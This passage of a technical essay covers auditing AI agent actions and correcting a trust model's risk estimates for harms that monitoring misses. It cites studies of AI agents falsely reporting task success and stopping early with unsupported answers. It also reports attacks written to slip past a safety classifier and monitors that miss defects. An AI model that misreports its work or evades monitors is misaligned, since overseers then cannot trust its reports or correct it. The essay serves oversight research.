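The most direct method is to pick actions at random from those labelled safe and check each one closely. If an agent changed a folder's permissions, for example, an auditor might list everyone who gained access and ask the folder's owner whether they should have it. Skimming the log isn't enough, because the "safe" label probably came from the same log.

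Suppose 50 of an agent's actions have a recorded harm and another 10,000 have the label "safe". Auditors check 400 of the 10,000 and find six harmful ones, or 1.5%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.55% to 3.2%. (It leaves out any harm rate that would give a count as low as six, or as high as six, less than 2.5% of the time.) The 10,000 actions therefore contain about 150 missed harms, though there could be as few as 55 or as many as 320. The detection rate is about

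50 / (50 + 150) = 25%,

with an interval from 13% to 48%. That is wide, but before the audit d could have been anything from 0.5% to 100%.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that this kind of sample is hard to replace. They study AI agents that screen items for a human expert, who sees only what the agents pass on. In their example, agents pass on 200 of 1,000 papers and the expert accepts 120. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 might be acceptable, so the agents may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the good papers. Without assumptions about how the agents make mistakes, only a random check of the papers the agents rejected can narrow that range. Checking 192 of them is enough to estimate the missed papers, as a share of all submissions, to within five percentage points, regardless of the number of agents.

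#### Auditors make mistakes too

If auditors catch only 80% of the harms in the actions they check, the estimate rises from 1.5% to 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9%. If they also raise false alarms, the developer needs the full correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models that grade other models. With p as the share of actions the auditors call harmful, s as their catch rate and f as their false-alarm rate, the corrected harm rate is

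(p − f) / (s − f).

A false-alarm rate of just 1% would lower the estimate from 1.9% to 0.6%, because about four of the six findings would be mistakes. So when harm is rare, it is worth having a second person confirm every finding.

The developer can measure s by giving auditors cases with known answers, but a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If auditors catch 16 of 20 known harms, s could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected estimate between 1.6% and 2.7%. The correction also becomes unstable when s is close to f (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With s at 10% and f at 1%, an error of half a percentage point in p would shift the result by more than five points. A catch rate measured on deleted files may also be wrong for exposed folders.

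#### Sampling risky actions more heavily

With a simple random sample, auditors spend most of their time on routine actions. The developer can instead divide actions into groups, called strata, and have auditors check a larger share of the risky actions. Here, auditors split the same 400 checks evenly between two groups.

| | File edits | Database commands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
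| Audited | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Found harmful | 1 (0.5%) | 21 (10.5%) | 22 |
| Estimated missed harms | 45 | 105 | 150 |

To estimate the overall rate, the developer has to multiply each group's rate by that group's share of all actions, then add the results. Dividing 22 by 400 would give 5.5%, which is too high because database commands make up half of the audits but only a tenth of the actions. The weighted estimate is again 1.5%, and a simple random sample would need about 600 audits to be as precise. The developer also gets a separate rate for each kind of action, which matters because differences in d can reverse a trust model's ranking.

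The weights can make the estimate depend heavily on a single finding. Each audited edit represents 45 edits, so finding one more harmful edit would raise the estimate from 150 to 195, while one more harmful database command would add only five. Checking too few edits can therefore cancel out the benefit of checking riskier actions more often, and checking no routine actions would leave the harm rate of those actions unknown.

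### When reviewers check only suspicious actions

Many developers already review the actions that their monitoring flags. These reviews find harm, but they mislead developers about how well the monitoring works. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, because doctors usually verify a diagnosis only when an earlier test was positive. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

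*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with 500 hypothetical patients who have a scan for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancer found by biopsy | 50 (67%) | 5 (12.5%) |
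| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies each group's cancer rate to everyone in that group, as in the stratified audit, which gives an estimated 117 cancers, of which the scan caught 67, or 57%. The scan's specificity, the share of healthy patients with a normal result, rises from 58% to 91%. For an agent, monitoring corresponds to the scan and close review to the biopsy. Without any reviews of unflagged actions, the monitoring would appear to catch every harm.

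The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because of other symptoms, the cancer rate among the remaining 360 is probably lower than 12.5%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeats the advice to verify a random share of the negatives. This can be hard in medicine. In the paper's data from a prostate cancer study, only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, and he had it because software had spotted a lesion.

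A random sample of unflagged actions avoids that problem but can still be too small. In the scan example, the corrected catch rate would be 77% if the 40 biopsies found two cancers, 87% if they found one, and 100% if they found none. A monitoring system that misses some harms could therefore, by chance, appear perfect after 40 random checks.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. A review of 145 studies of medical tests, cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, found that 26% had it without their authors realising.

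### Two independent detectors

If a developer has two separate ways of finding harm, the overlap in what they find gives a rough estimate of how much harm both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose users report 30 harms, and a nightly scan of the affected systems finds 20, of which users also reported 10. Users therefore caught half of the harms the scan found. If they caught half of all harms, the total is

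30 × 20 / 10 = 60.

Together, the two detectors found 40 different harms out of an estimated 60, so both missed about 20, and their combined detection rate is about 67%. Small changes in the overlap have a large effect on the estimated total, which would be 75 if the detectors had eight harms in common and 50 if they had 12.

This calculation assumes that users are equally likely to report a harm whether or not the scan finds it. This assumption fails if some harms are invisible to both. Suppose there are really 100 harms, and 40 leave no trace that users or the scan could notice. The two detectors could still find 30 and 20 of the other 60, with 10 in common. The estimate would again be 60 harms in total, which implies that they missed 20, but they would actually have missed 60.

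Even mild dependence between detectors can make the estimated share of missed items much too low. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulated three detectors, one of which found 60% of the items that another had found and 50% of those the other had missed. Together, the three found 87.5% of all items, but assuming that the first two were independent gave an estimate of 95.4%. The estimated share of missed items was therefore 4.6%, when the true share was 12.5%.

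Chang and Zhang treat such an estimate as a minimum when detectors tend to miss the same things. In their example, three AI reviewers found the 120 acceptable papers. Each reviewer alone found 30, each pair found another six, and all three found the remaining 12. Among the papers that the third reviewer missed, the first two therefore found 30 each separately and six in common. By the same reasoning as before, at least

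30 × 30 / 6 = 150

acceptable papers escaped all three. The reviewers found at most 44% of the good papers, but the figure could still be as low as 13%. Overlap can show that detection is worse than it looks, but it can't show that detection is good.

Detectors that specialise cause the opposite error. If users mostly report deleted files and the scan mostly finds exposed folders, few harms will be found by both and the estimate will be far too high. The same happens if an engineer fixes each problem as soon as a user reports it, before the scan can find it. The developer should let both detectors finish and record which of them found each harm. More detectors also help. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates.

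### Seeded faults

A developer can also create harm on purpose and measure how much of it the monitoring detects. AWS's honeypots and the dangerous prompts that Anthropic showed to testers both work this way. Developers should do this in a contained environment, such as a copy of the company's folders with invented salaries, to protect real people and data.

Suppose the developer plants 50 harmful permission changes and monitoring detects ten. The estimated detection rate is 20%, with an exact interval from 10% to 34%. If monitoring has also recorded 60 real harms from permission changes, the estimated total is 60/0.2, or 300.

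The main advantage of planting faults is that the developer knows the truth about each one, which can expose a blind spot in the detector. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number 15% of the time. One detector counted a result as double-checked mainly when the agent repeated the calculation. But agents often carried on with the correct number without comment, for instance using 30 in the next step when the calculator had returned 29. Depending on the model, this happened in 10% to 85% of the faults whose effect was clear. The detector recorded no check in these cases, even though the agent had avoided the error.

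Results for one kind of fault may not apply to another. In the same study, several models repeated suspicious calculations in arithmetic problems but never did so in chemistry problems, although they had the same calculator.

#### Are planted faults easier to notice?

The method assumes that monitoring is as likely to detect a planted fault as a natural one. The best evidence against this comes from a software security study, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022). It tested eight fuzzers, which look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. In 16 test programs, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones, despite over 80 years of computing time across the whole study.

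Bundt and colleagues suggest that planted bugs tend to sit close to the code a program runs most often. In one program, the fuzzers found only one of 97 planted bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, although some may have been impossible to trigger. Planted harm from an agent could be too easy to find for similar reasons. A developer is likely to plant a salary folder open to the whole company, while the natural harm might be a former contractor's continued access to a single file. If the monitoring notices 20% of planted permission changes but only 10% of natural ones, the real total in the example above is 600 harms, not 300.

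Simulated failures have a related weakness. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests its detectors partly on simulated data and warns that the simulator builds in the patterns the detectors look for.

Planted faults can also be too hard to notice. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past auto mode's classifier, which missed 7% of them after improvements. Anthropic cautions against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

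Containing the seeded harms also biases the estimate. Nobody will complain about a leak of invented salaries, so the test measures how well the monitoring software detects the leak but not the chance that a real employee would notice. One way to check a seeded estimate is to also audit a common kind of action and see whether the two detection rates roughly agree.

### Checking the result before recording success

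These methods estimate how much harm the labels miss. Requiring positive evidence before counting an action as a success can reduce that amount. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the software around an agent shouldn't accept a task as complete until specified evidence exists.

Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence from soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a fixed program can accept or reject it by checking the outside world, without trusting anything the agent wrote. For a code fix, they require a record of the changed files, a run of the developer's tests, the result of that run and a link between the result and those exact changes. The agent's statement that the tests passed is soft evidence. If an agent deletes shared branches, a developer could require hard evidence that the deleted branches match the user's list, none of them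 contained unmerged work and a backup restores correctly.

Their evidence for the proposal is retrospective. They examined 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system wrongly claimed success. In each case, they judged that a simple check would have stopped anyone from accepting the claim. They acknowledge that when the action is destructive, the check comes too late to prevent the damage. Of 12 public agent systems they reviewed, 11 recorded the output of the agent's tools, but only two required this kind of evidence before completion. They didn't test experimentally whether adding the requirement reduces harm.

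In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a similar requirement, though on synthetic data tasks such as looking up and adding figures. Agents could finish only if every part of the answer cited a valid tool result and a program could recalculate the answer from those results. In 66 runs that started with the work incomplete, agents under this rule never stopped early with an unsupported answer. Under an existing, more permissive controller, they did so in 40 of 66 runs. The stricter rule didn't reduce the number of properly completed tasks (97 of 132, against 92 under the permissive controller) and cost about a quarter of a cent more per run.

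Liu chose the tasks and most of the faults with these checks in mind, so the perfect score probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary work. He also stresses that the evidence supports only the answer, and doesn't show that the underlying data are true or that an action was safe. For example, an agent could prove that it shared the folder the user named, even if that folder contained everyone's salaries.

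#### "Checked" and "nothing reported" are different labels

A developer who adds such checks should record their results separately from the absence of complaints, because labeling both "safe" would hide a difference in risk. In the earlier example, a permission change with nothing reported still had a 5.4% chance of being harmful. If a check catches 90% of harmful changes, a change that passes it has about a 0.6% chance of being harmful.

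The record should also include what the check covered. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, such as problems with the cart contents or order confirmation. The gate failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules, so a pass meant little more than that the chatbot had replied.

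A language model in the same system had noticed many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but nothing connected those notes to the gate. No statistical correction could have recovered the true defect rate from the gate's results, because zero divided by any catch rate is still zero. Human review found problems that the gate's record did not show, though the study covers a single product and its authors work for the company that makes it.

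### The cost of finding rare harms

Random audits work well when missed harms are fairly common. If only one "safe" action in 10,000 is harmful, 400 audits will almost certainly find nothing, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the harm rate, which is 75 times the true rate. A 95% chance of finding even one harmful action takes about 30,000 audits. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Finding about ten harmful actions, enough for a rough estimate of the rate, takes 100,000 audits. If auditors catch only 80% of the harms, both audit counts rise by a quarter.

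Stratified sampling helps a great deal if the developer knows which actions are most likely to contain missed harms. Suppose 5% of the actions contain 80% of the missed harms, and the harm rate in that group is 16 in 10,000. About 1,900 audits of that group would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the developer would need about 140,000 audits of the other actions for the same chance, so the claim that most of the harm is in the risky 5% would remain largely untested.

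A second model could scan every action and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. With those error rates, the second model would have to scan about 36,000 actions for a 95% chance of catching at least one harm, but people would review only about 150 flagged actions instead of 30,000. This works only if the second model can detect harms that the trust model missed, so it should have information that the trust model lacked, such as the state of the files after the action. For harms that both models miss, seeded faults are usually the only practical test.

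## How can a trust model be calibrated on imperfect outcome labels?

An audit can show how much harm the outcome labels miss, but the trust model still learns from those labels, so its predictions need correcting. The usual tools for checking and adjusting probabilities don't correct for the missed harm, because they compare the predictions with the same incomplete labels.

### Calibrated to noticed harm

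Of the 10,000 permission changes in the earlier example, 600 did harm, but only 60 have a recorded harm. A trust model that gives every change a risk of 0.6% therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. The developer might check the model with a reliability diagram, which plots average predictions against observed frequencies. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model has a single point, at 0.6% predicted and 0.6% recorded, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

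The Brier score even favours the wrong model.

| Predicted risk | Brier score, recorded harm | Brier score, actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.0060 | 0.0593 |
| 6% | 0.0089 | 0.0564 |

Lower is better, so a developer who only has recorded harm would reject the model that is right.

Recalibrating on outcome labels causes the same error. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that turns a model's scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. If a model correctly predicted 6%, either method would lower the prediction to 0.6%.

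*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains that a classifier trained on incomplete labels estimates the probability that a case is labeled, although the goal is to estimate the probability that it is positive. Medical data have this problem too. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that many studies count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women less often for heart disease, a model trained on those data may recommend fewer tests for women.

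### Dividing by the detection rate

Statisticians call this setting positive-unlabelled learning. A recorded harm is a known positive, while a "safe" label is treated as no label at all. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show how to recover the true probabilities. Let g(x) be the predicted probability that an action with features x leads to a recorded harm. Without false alarms, that happens only if the action does harm and someone notices, so

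g(x) = P(harm | x) × d,

and therefore

P(harm | x) = g(x) / d.

With d at 10%, the prediction of 0.6% becomes 6%.

The formula assumes that every harm has the same chance of being noticed, which Elkan and Noto call the "selected completely at random" assumption. If it holds, the correction doesn't change how the model ranks actions, so it matters only when the developer needs actual probabilities, for example to set a threshold. The assumption also means g(x) can't exceed d. If d is 10% and the model predicts a 15% chance of recorded harm, the corrected risk is 150%, so either the prediction or the estimate of d must be wrong.

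Dividing g(x) by d works only if g(x) is already calibrated to recorded harm, so the developer can first recalibrate it with Platt scaling or isotonic regression. The division multiplies any remaining error by 1/d. If d is 10%, an error of 0.1 percentage points becomes 1 percentage point.

#### Estimating d

Elkan and Noto estimate d from the labels themselves, by averaging g(x) over the known positives in a validation set. In their example, this gave 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. But this works only if the features identify positive cases almost with certainty. The trust model above predicts 0.6% for every permission change, so its average over the recorded harms is also 0.6%. Using that as d would make the corrected harm rate 100%.

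As shown earlier, the labels alone don't determine d. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), the usual workarounds assume that infrequent labelling explains as many of the missing labels as possible. For a trust model, that means choosing a low d and a high harm rate.

A random audit like the one in the last section is a better source. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) also mentions labelling a small random sample. A survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), calculates d by dividing the recorded rate by the true rate. For permission changes, d is 0.6/6, or 10%.

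#### When d differs between kinds of action

Using a single detection rate for all actions can cause large errors. The file deletions in the earlier example had a harm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%. Together, the 10,000 deletions and 10,000 permission changes caused 800 harms, of which people recorded 240, so the overall detection rate is 30%.

| | File deletions | Permission changes | Both |
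|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm rate | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Divided by the overall d (30%) | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Divided by each kind's own d | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| True harm rate | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Dividing by the overall d gives the right total, but it gives the higher estimate to the kind of action that should have the lower one. A developer who checked only the total would miss this error.

Separate detection rates fix this example, but d could also vary within each kind. If people notice most harms in busy folders and few in quiet ones, the corrected model will still underestimate the risk in quiet folders. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods for such data either need a labelling probability for each case or make overly restrictive assumptions. A few hundred audits can estimate detection rates for a handful of groups, but not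 for every action.

#### Training and testing with corrected labels

The developer can also correct the training data instead of the predictions. Elkan and Noto keep each known positive as it is and split each unlabelled case into two copies, one positive and one negative. The positive copy gets the weight

w = ((1 − d) / d) × (g(x) / (1 − g(x))),

and the negative copy gets 1 − w. For a permission change labelled "safe", w is 9 × 0.006/0.994, or about 5.4%, which matches the share of those actions that did harm.

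Test results also need correcting. Suppose the trust model flags 1,000 permission changes. 200 of the changes did harm, but only 20 of those harms were recorded. Measured against the labels, 2% of the model's warnings are justified, but the true figure is 20%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that a developer can correct standard performance curves if they know the true share of positives among the unlabelled cases.

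### Correcting for false alarms as well

If people sometimes blame the agent for harm it didn't do, dividing by d also inflates those mistakes. If they wrongly blame it for 0.5% of harmless permission changes, the recorded harm rate rises from 0.6% to 1.07%, and dividing by 10% gives 10.7% instead of the true 6%.

The standard remedy comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which warns that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. It is the same formula that corrects for auditors' mistakes. With f as the false-alarm rate, the recorded rate p is

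p = d × h + f × (1 − h),

and solving for h gives

h = (p − f) / (d − f).

For the permission changes, this is (1.07 − 0.5)/(10 − 0.5), or 6%.

The developer now has to know f very accurately. The estimate would be 5% if they assumed f was 0.6%, 0.8% if they assumed it was 1%, and negative if they assumed it was 1.1%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible result, such as a negative estimate, means the assumed error rates can't have produced the recorded rate. The assumed rates may be wrong, or they may come from a validation study that doesn't match the data.

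Edwards and colleagues also show how uncertain a corrected estimate can be. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which the researchers had estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

False alarms are easier to remove from an agent's record than to correct for. Only 107 of the 10,000 permission changes have a recorded harm, so a second person could check all 107. Once the 47 false ones are gone, dividing the recorded harm rate by d is enough. The developer should also be careful when applying the full formula to individual predictions. With f at 0.5%, any action with a 0.3% predicted chance of recorded harm gets a negative risk, and if that is rounded up to zero, the model will give the action no chance of causing harm.

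### Weighting actions by their chance of being checked

The corrections so far adjust labels that people assigned to every action. Inverse-probability weighting instead uses only the actions whose results the developer knows, and makes each one stand for similar actions whose results are unknown. If an action had a probability π of being checked, it counts as 1/π actions:

estimated harm rate = (1/N) × sum of (result / π) over the checked actions,

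where N is the number of all actions and the result is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. In the last section's stratified audit, auditors checked one file edit in 45, so each stood for 45 edits. The same weights can go into the training loss. They can also correct for blocking, with π as the chance that the trust model let the action run.

The method becomes unstable when π is small. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 mass deletions, 20% of which would do harm, and the trust model allows a random 1%. Ten deletions run, and each harmful one is counted as 100. The true number of harms is 200, but the estimate will typically be off by about 126, and there is an 11% chance that none of the ten does harm and the estimate is zero. If the trust model blocks every mass deletion, π is zero and the weight 1/π is undefined.

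Chang and Wiens make the same point about medical tests. If a patient's chance of being tested can be as low as η, the variance of the weighted estimate grows roughly as 1/(η(1 − η)), which is about 11 when η is 10% and about 1,000 when it is 0.1%. Decisions based on a threshold push these chances towards 0 or 1.

Chang and Wiens propose a method that avoids dividing by small probabilities. It fills in each untested patient's result with the model's current prediction, then refits the model so that the predicted risk, multiplied by the chance of a test, also agrees with the recorded results. It repeats these two steps. In their experiments on synthetic and clinical data, this reduced bias between groups without making the rankings worse. They acknowledge that the method can't learn about patients who have no chance of being tested.

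#### When the reason for checking is missing from the data

Both methods also assume that the recorded features explain who gets checked. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how badly a model can fail when they don't.

Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery. Doctors can confirm a blocked artery only with an invasive test, which few patients have, and the models were trained on patients who had it. Among tested patients, the models reached an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is chance. When the models were used to rank untested patients by their risk of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days, the AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, so patients ranked as lower risk tended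 to do worse.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' reasons for testing. Doctors test patients with a normal ECG mainly when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test that isn't part of the model's input. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore become a sign of disease. The two groups had different outcome measures, which could explain part of the drop, but results from other models support Schubert and colleagues' explanation. Models trained on heart attacks ranked the untested patients fairly well (0.680 to 0.709). A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, scored 0.310.

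In a simulation of this mechanism, weighting by a testing probability estimated from the model's input left the AUROC unchanged at 0.378. Weighting by the true probabilities, which took into account the information hidden from the model, raised it to 0.638.

Something similar could happen with an agent if reviewers checked harmless-looking permission changes only after a colleague complained in a chat that the trust model never sees. Most of the harmless-looking changes they checked would be harmful, and the trust model could learn that looking harmless is a sign of danger. Random audits avoid this because the developer sets the probability of each check and knows exactly what that probability depends on.

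### Combining cheap labels with a few audits

Audits are accurate but expensive, while outcome labels are cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference combines them. It averages the cheap labels over all actions, then uses a random audit to measure and remove their average error:

estimated harm rate = average cheap label over all actions + average of (audit result − cheap label) over the audited actions.

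This is right on average if the audited actions are a random sample and the auditors are correct. The quality of the cheap labels affects only the precision, and d doesn't have to be constant. The table shows the expected results of auditing 400 of the 10,000 actions of each kind, chosen regardless of their labels.

| | File deletions | Permission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm rate | 1.8% | 0.6% |
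| Expected correction from the audit | +0.2 points | +5.4 points |
| Corrected harm rate | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Typical error using audits alone | 0.70 points | 1.19 points |
| Typical error using both | 0.26 points | 1.13 points |
| Audits needed for the same precision without cheap labels | 2,900 | 440 |

For deletions, the outcome labels help as much as about 2,500 extra audits would, but for permission changes they help only as much as about 40. A second model's verdicts might work better than outcome labels for permission changes. If that model was trained on audited actions, the correction has to be calculated from other audited actions, because the model will look more accurate than it is on the ones it was trained on.

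The method can also appear more precise than it is when missed harms are rare. The audit of 400 deletions will find 0.8 missed harms on average, and 45% of the time it will find none. The estimated correction is then zero, with no apparent uncertainty. The rule of three is safer in that case, since it allows for missed harm in up to 0.75% of deletions.

The corrected harm rate is an average for a group of actions, so it doesn't give the risk of each one. To train a model, the developer can apply the same correction to the training loss, by averaging the loss on the imperfect labels and adding the average change in loss when audit results replace those labels.

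### Using a range when the assumptions fail

When the developer knows d only roughly, a range can still be enough to make a decision. If the detection rate for permission changes is between 5% and 20%, a recorded harm rate of 0.6% implies a true rate between 3% and 12%. If the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 1%, it should ask anywhere in that range.

Blocked actions widen the range of possible harm rates because their outcomes can't be observed. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 9,000 run, and audits show that 90 of those did harm. The 1,000 blocked actions might all have been harmless or all harmful, so the harm rate for all 10,000 is between 0.9% and 10.9%. The width of this range always equals the share of actions that were blocked, so collecting more outcomes for the allowed actions won't narrow it.

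Comparing two models can be easier than measuring either one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers the possible values of the missing outcomes that most favour the current model, which are those that make it right about every missing case. If a new model still makes fewer mistakes, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

For example, suppose the current trust model is wrong about 60 of 900 actions with known outcomes, and a new one is wrong about 40. They disagree on 15 of another 100 actions that never ran. Even if the current model is right about all 15, the new one still makes 5 fewer mistakes overall. If they disagreed on 25, the new one could make 5 more mistakes than the current one, so the comparison would be undecided.

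The paper addresses a harder problem, in which the new model must be more accurate for two groups of people without treating them less equally. Its formal result also excludes types of cases whose outcomes nobody ever sees, although the simple count above doesn't need that condition. The count treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a developer who cares more about allowing harmful actions than about blocking harmless ones would need to give the first kind of mistake more weight.

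### Adjusting caution while the agent runs

The corrections so far use a fixed record. A developer can instead have the system become more cautious after each harm and less cautious after each harmless action. Overman and Bayati (2026) propose one such method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. It can keep the long-run rate of harm below a chosen target.

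At each step, the agent has several possible actions, including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. Each action has a score U for how useful it seems to the agent. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, also score each action. The penalty Δ adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

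U − λΔ,

where λ controls how cautious it is. If an action has a U of 0.9 and a Δ of 0.5, and the baseline has a U of 0.2, the system chooses the action as long as λ is below 1.4.

After each action, the system observes a loss, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm in the simplest case, and updates λ:

λ ← λ + η(loss − α).

Here α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 1% and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.099 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.001. Thus 99 harmless actions cancel one harmful action, so λ is stable when 1% of actions do harm.

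#### The guarantee

Let λ₀ be the starting value and Λ the level at which the system always chooses the baseline. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((Λ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n.

Adding up the updates to λ shows that the average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by ηn. λ can't rise above Λ + η, because once it passes Λ the system chooses only the baseline, which causes no loss, and λ stops rising. If Λ is 2 above the starting value and η is 0.1, the average loss exceeds α by at most 21/n, which is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 actions and 0.1 points after 21,000. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

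It needs a baseline that never causes harm. Asking the user may not qualify, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Doing nothing can cause harm too, for example if the agent fails to install a security update. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they give an action the same score, there is no penalty, and raising λ won't stop the action.

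Overman and Bayati extend the guarantee to two kinds of imperfect feedback. If the observed loss contains random errors that average zero, the excess they add shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the errors are limited in size but don't average zero, they can add a lasting excess as large as the biggest error.

The other extension covers losses that arrive late. If every loss arrives within D further actions, the excess grows by at most D/n, which can take a long time to become small. If an agent makes 20 deletions a day and harms take up to 90 days to discover, D is 1,800. After 18,000 deletions, or about two and a half years, the delay could still add as much as ten percentage points to the excess. The extension doesn't cover harms that nobody ever discovers.

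In an adversarial test with a coding agent, the rate of harm was 5.0% against a target of 5%. Overman and Bayati warn that true losses are often available only occasionally or come from a fallible judge. They also say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and that a safe baseline can be hard to specify.

#### What missed harms do to the guarantee

A missed harm is always recorded as a loss of 0 instead of 1, so these errors don't average to zero. They make the system less cautious after a harm that nobody noticed. Overman and Bayati don't work out this case, so the following result is an inference from their proof.

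Suppose the system updates λ using recorded harm. Recorded harm is also between 0 and 1, and it is zero whenever the system chooses the baseline, so the proof still works if recorded harm replaces the true loss. The guarantee therefore keeps the recorded harm rate at or below α in the long run. If people notice a constant share d of harms, independently of the action, the recorded rate approaches d times the true rate. It follows that in the long run

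true harm rate ≤ α / d.

If a system targets a harm rate of 1% but detects only 20% of harmful actions, it may allow harm in up to 5% of actions while its measured harm rate meets the target.

If d is known, the developer can set the target to d × α instead, which is 0.2% in this example. But this target will be wrong if d changes. When reviewers checked fewer actions each month in the earlier example, the detection rate fell from 80% to 13.5%. Under a 1% target for recorded harm, the limit on true harm would have risen from 1.25% to 7.4%. A change in the agent's work could also raise the limit, for example from 1.1% to 10% if the agent switched from file deletions to permission changes.

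The developer can calibrate the model more reliably by having auditors check a random sample of actions and updating λ only on their findings. If the auditors are right, the original guarantee then applies to the audited actions. Because those actions are chosen at random, the harm rate among all actions should be about the same. However, λ adjusts more slowly. If auditors check 5% of actions, reaching the same bound takes 20 times as many actions.

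### One procedure for correcting a trust model

The following procedure combines these methods, using the permission changes as an example.

1. **Audit a random sample.** Auditors check 400 of the 9,940 permission changes labelled "safe" and find 22 harmful ones, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 8.2%. A second person confirms those findings and the 60 recorded harms, so that false alarms don't distort the result.

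2. **Estimate d for each kind of action.** Adding the recorded harms gives an overall harm rate of about 6.1%, with a range from 4.1% to 8.8%. The detection rate is therefore about 10%, with a range from 7% to 15%. File deletions need their own audit.

3. **Correct the predictions.** The developer first calibrates the trust model to recorded harm, then divides its predictions by d. A change with a 0.3% chance of recorded harm now has an estimated risk of 3%, and one with a 1.2% chance has a risk of 12%.

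4. **Recalibrate on audited data.** The division won't be exactly right for every folder, so the developer fits Platt scaling to the audit results. Each audited action gets a weight of about 25, because auditors checked one in 25, and each recorded harm gets a weight of 1. With only 22 harmful findings, isotonic regression would mostly fit noise. The developer also keeps some audited actions for testing, since recorded labels would hide any remaining error.

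5. **Set thresholds by severity, using upper bounds.** Suppose all the known harms were minor and cost ten minutes each. At the upper bound of 8.8%, minor harms cost an average of 0.88 minutes per change, slightly less than the one minute it takes to ask the user. But if a severe harm would cost 960 minutes, 400 audits without one still allow a rate of 0.75%, or 7.2 minutes per change. The agent should therefore keep asking. It would take about 2,900 audits without a severe harm to bring that part of the cost below one minute.

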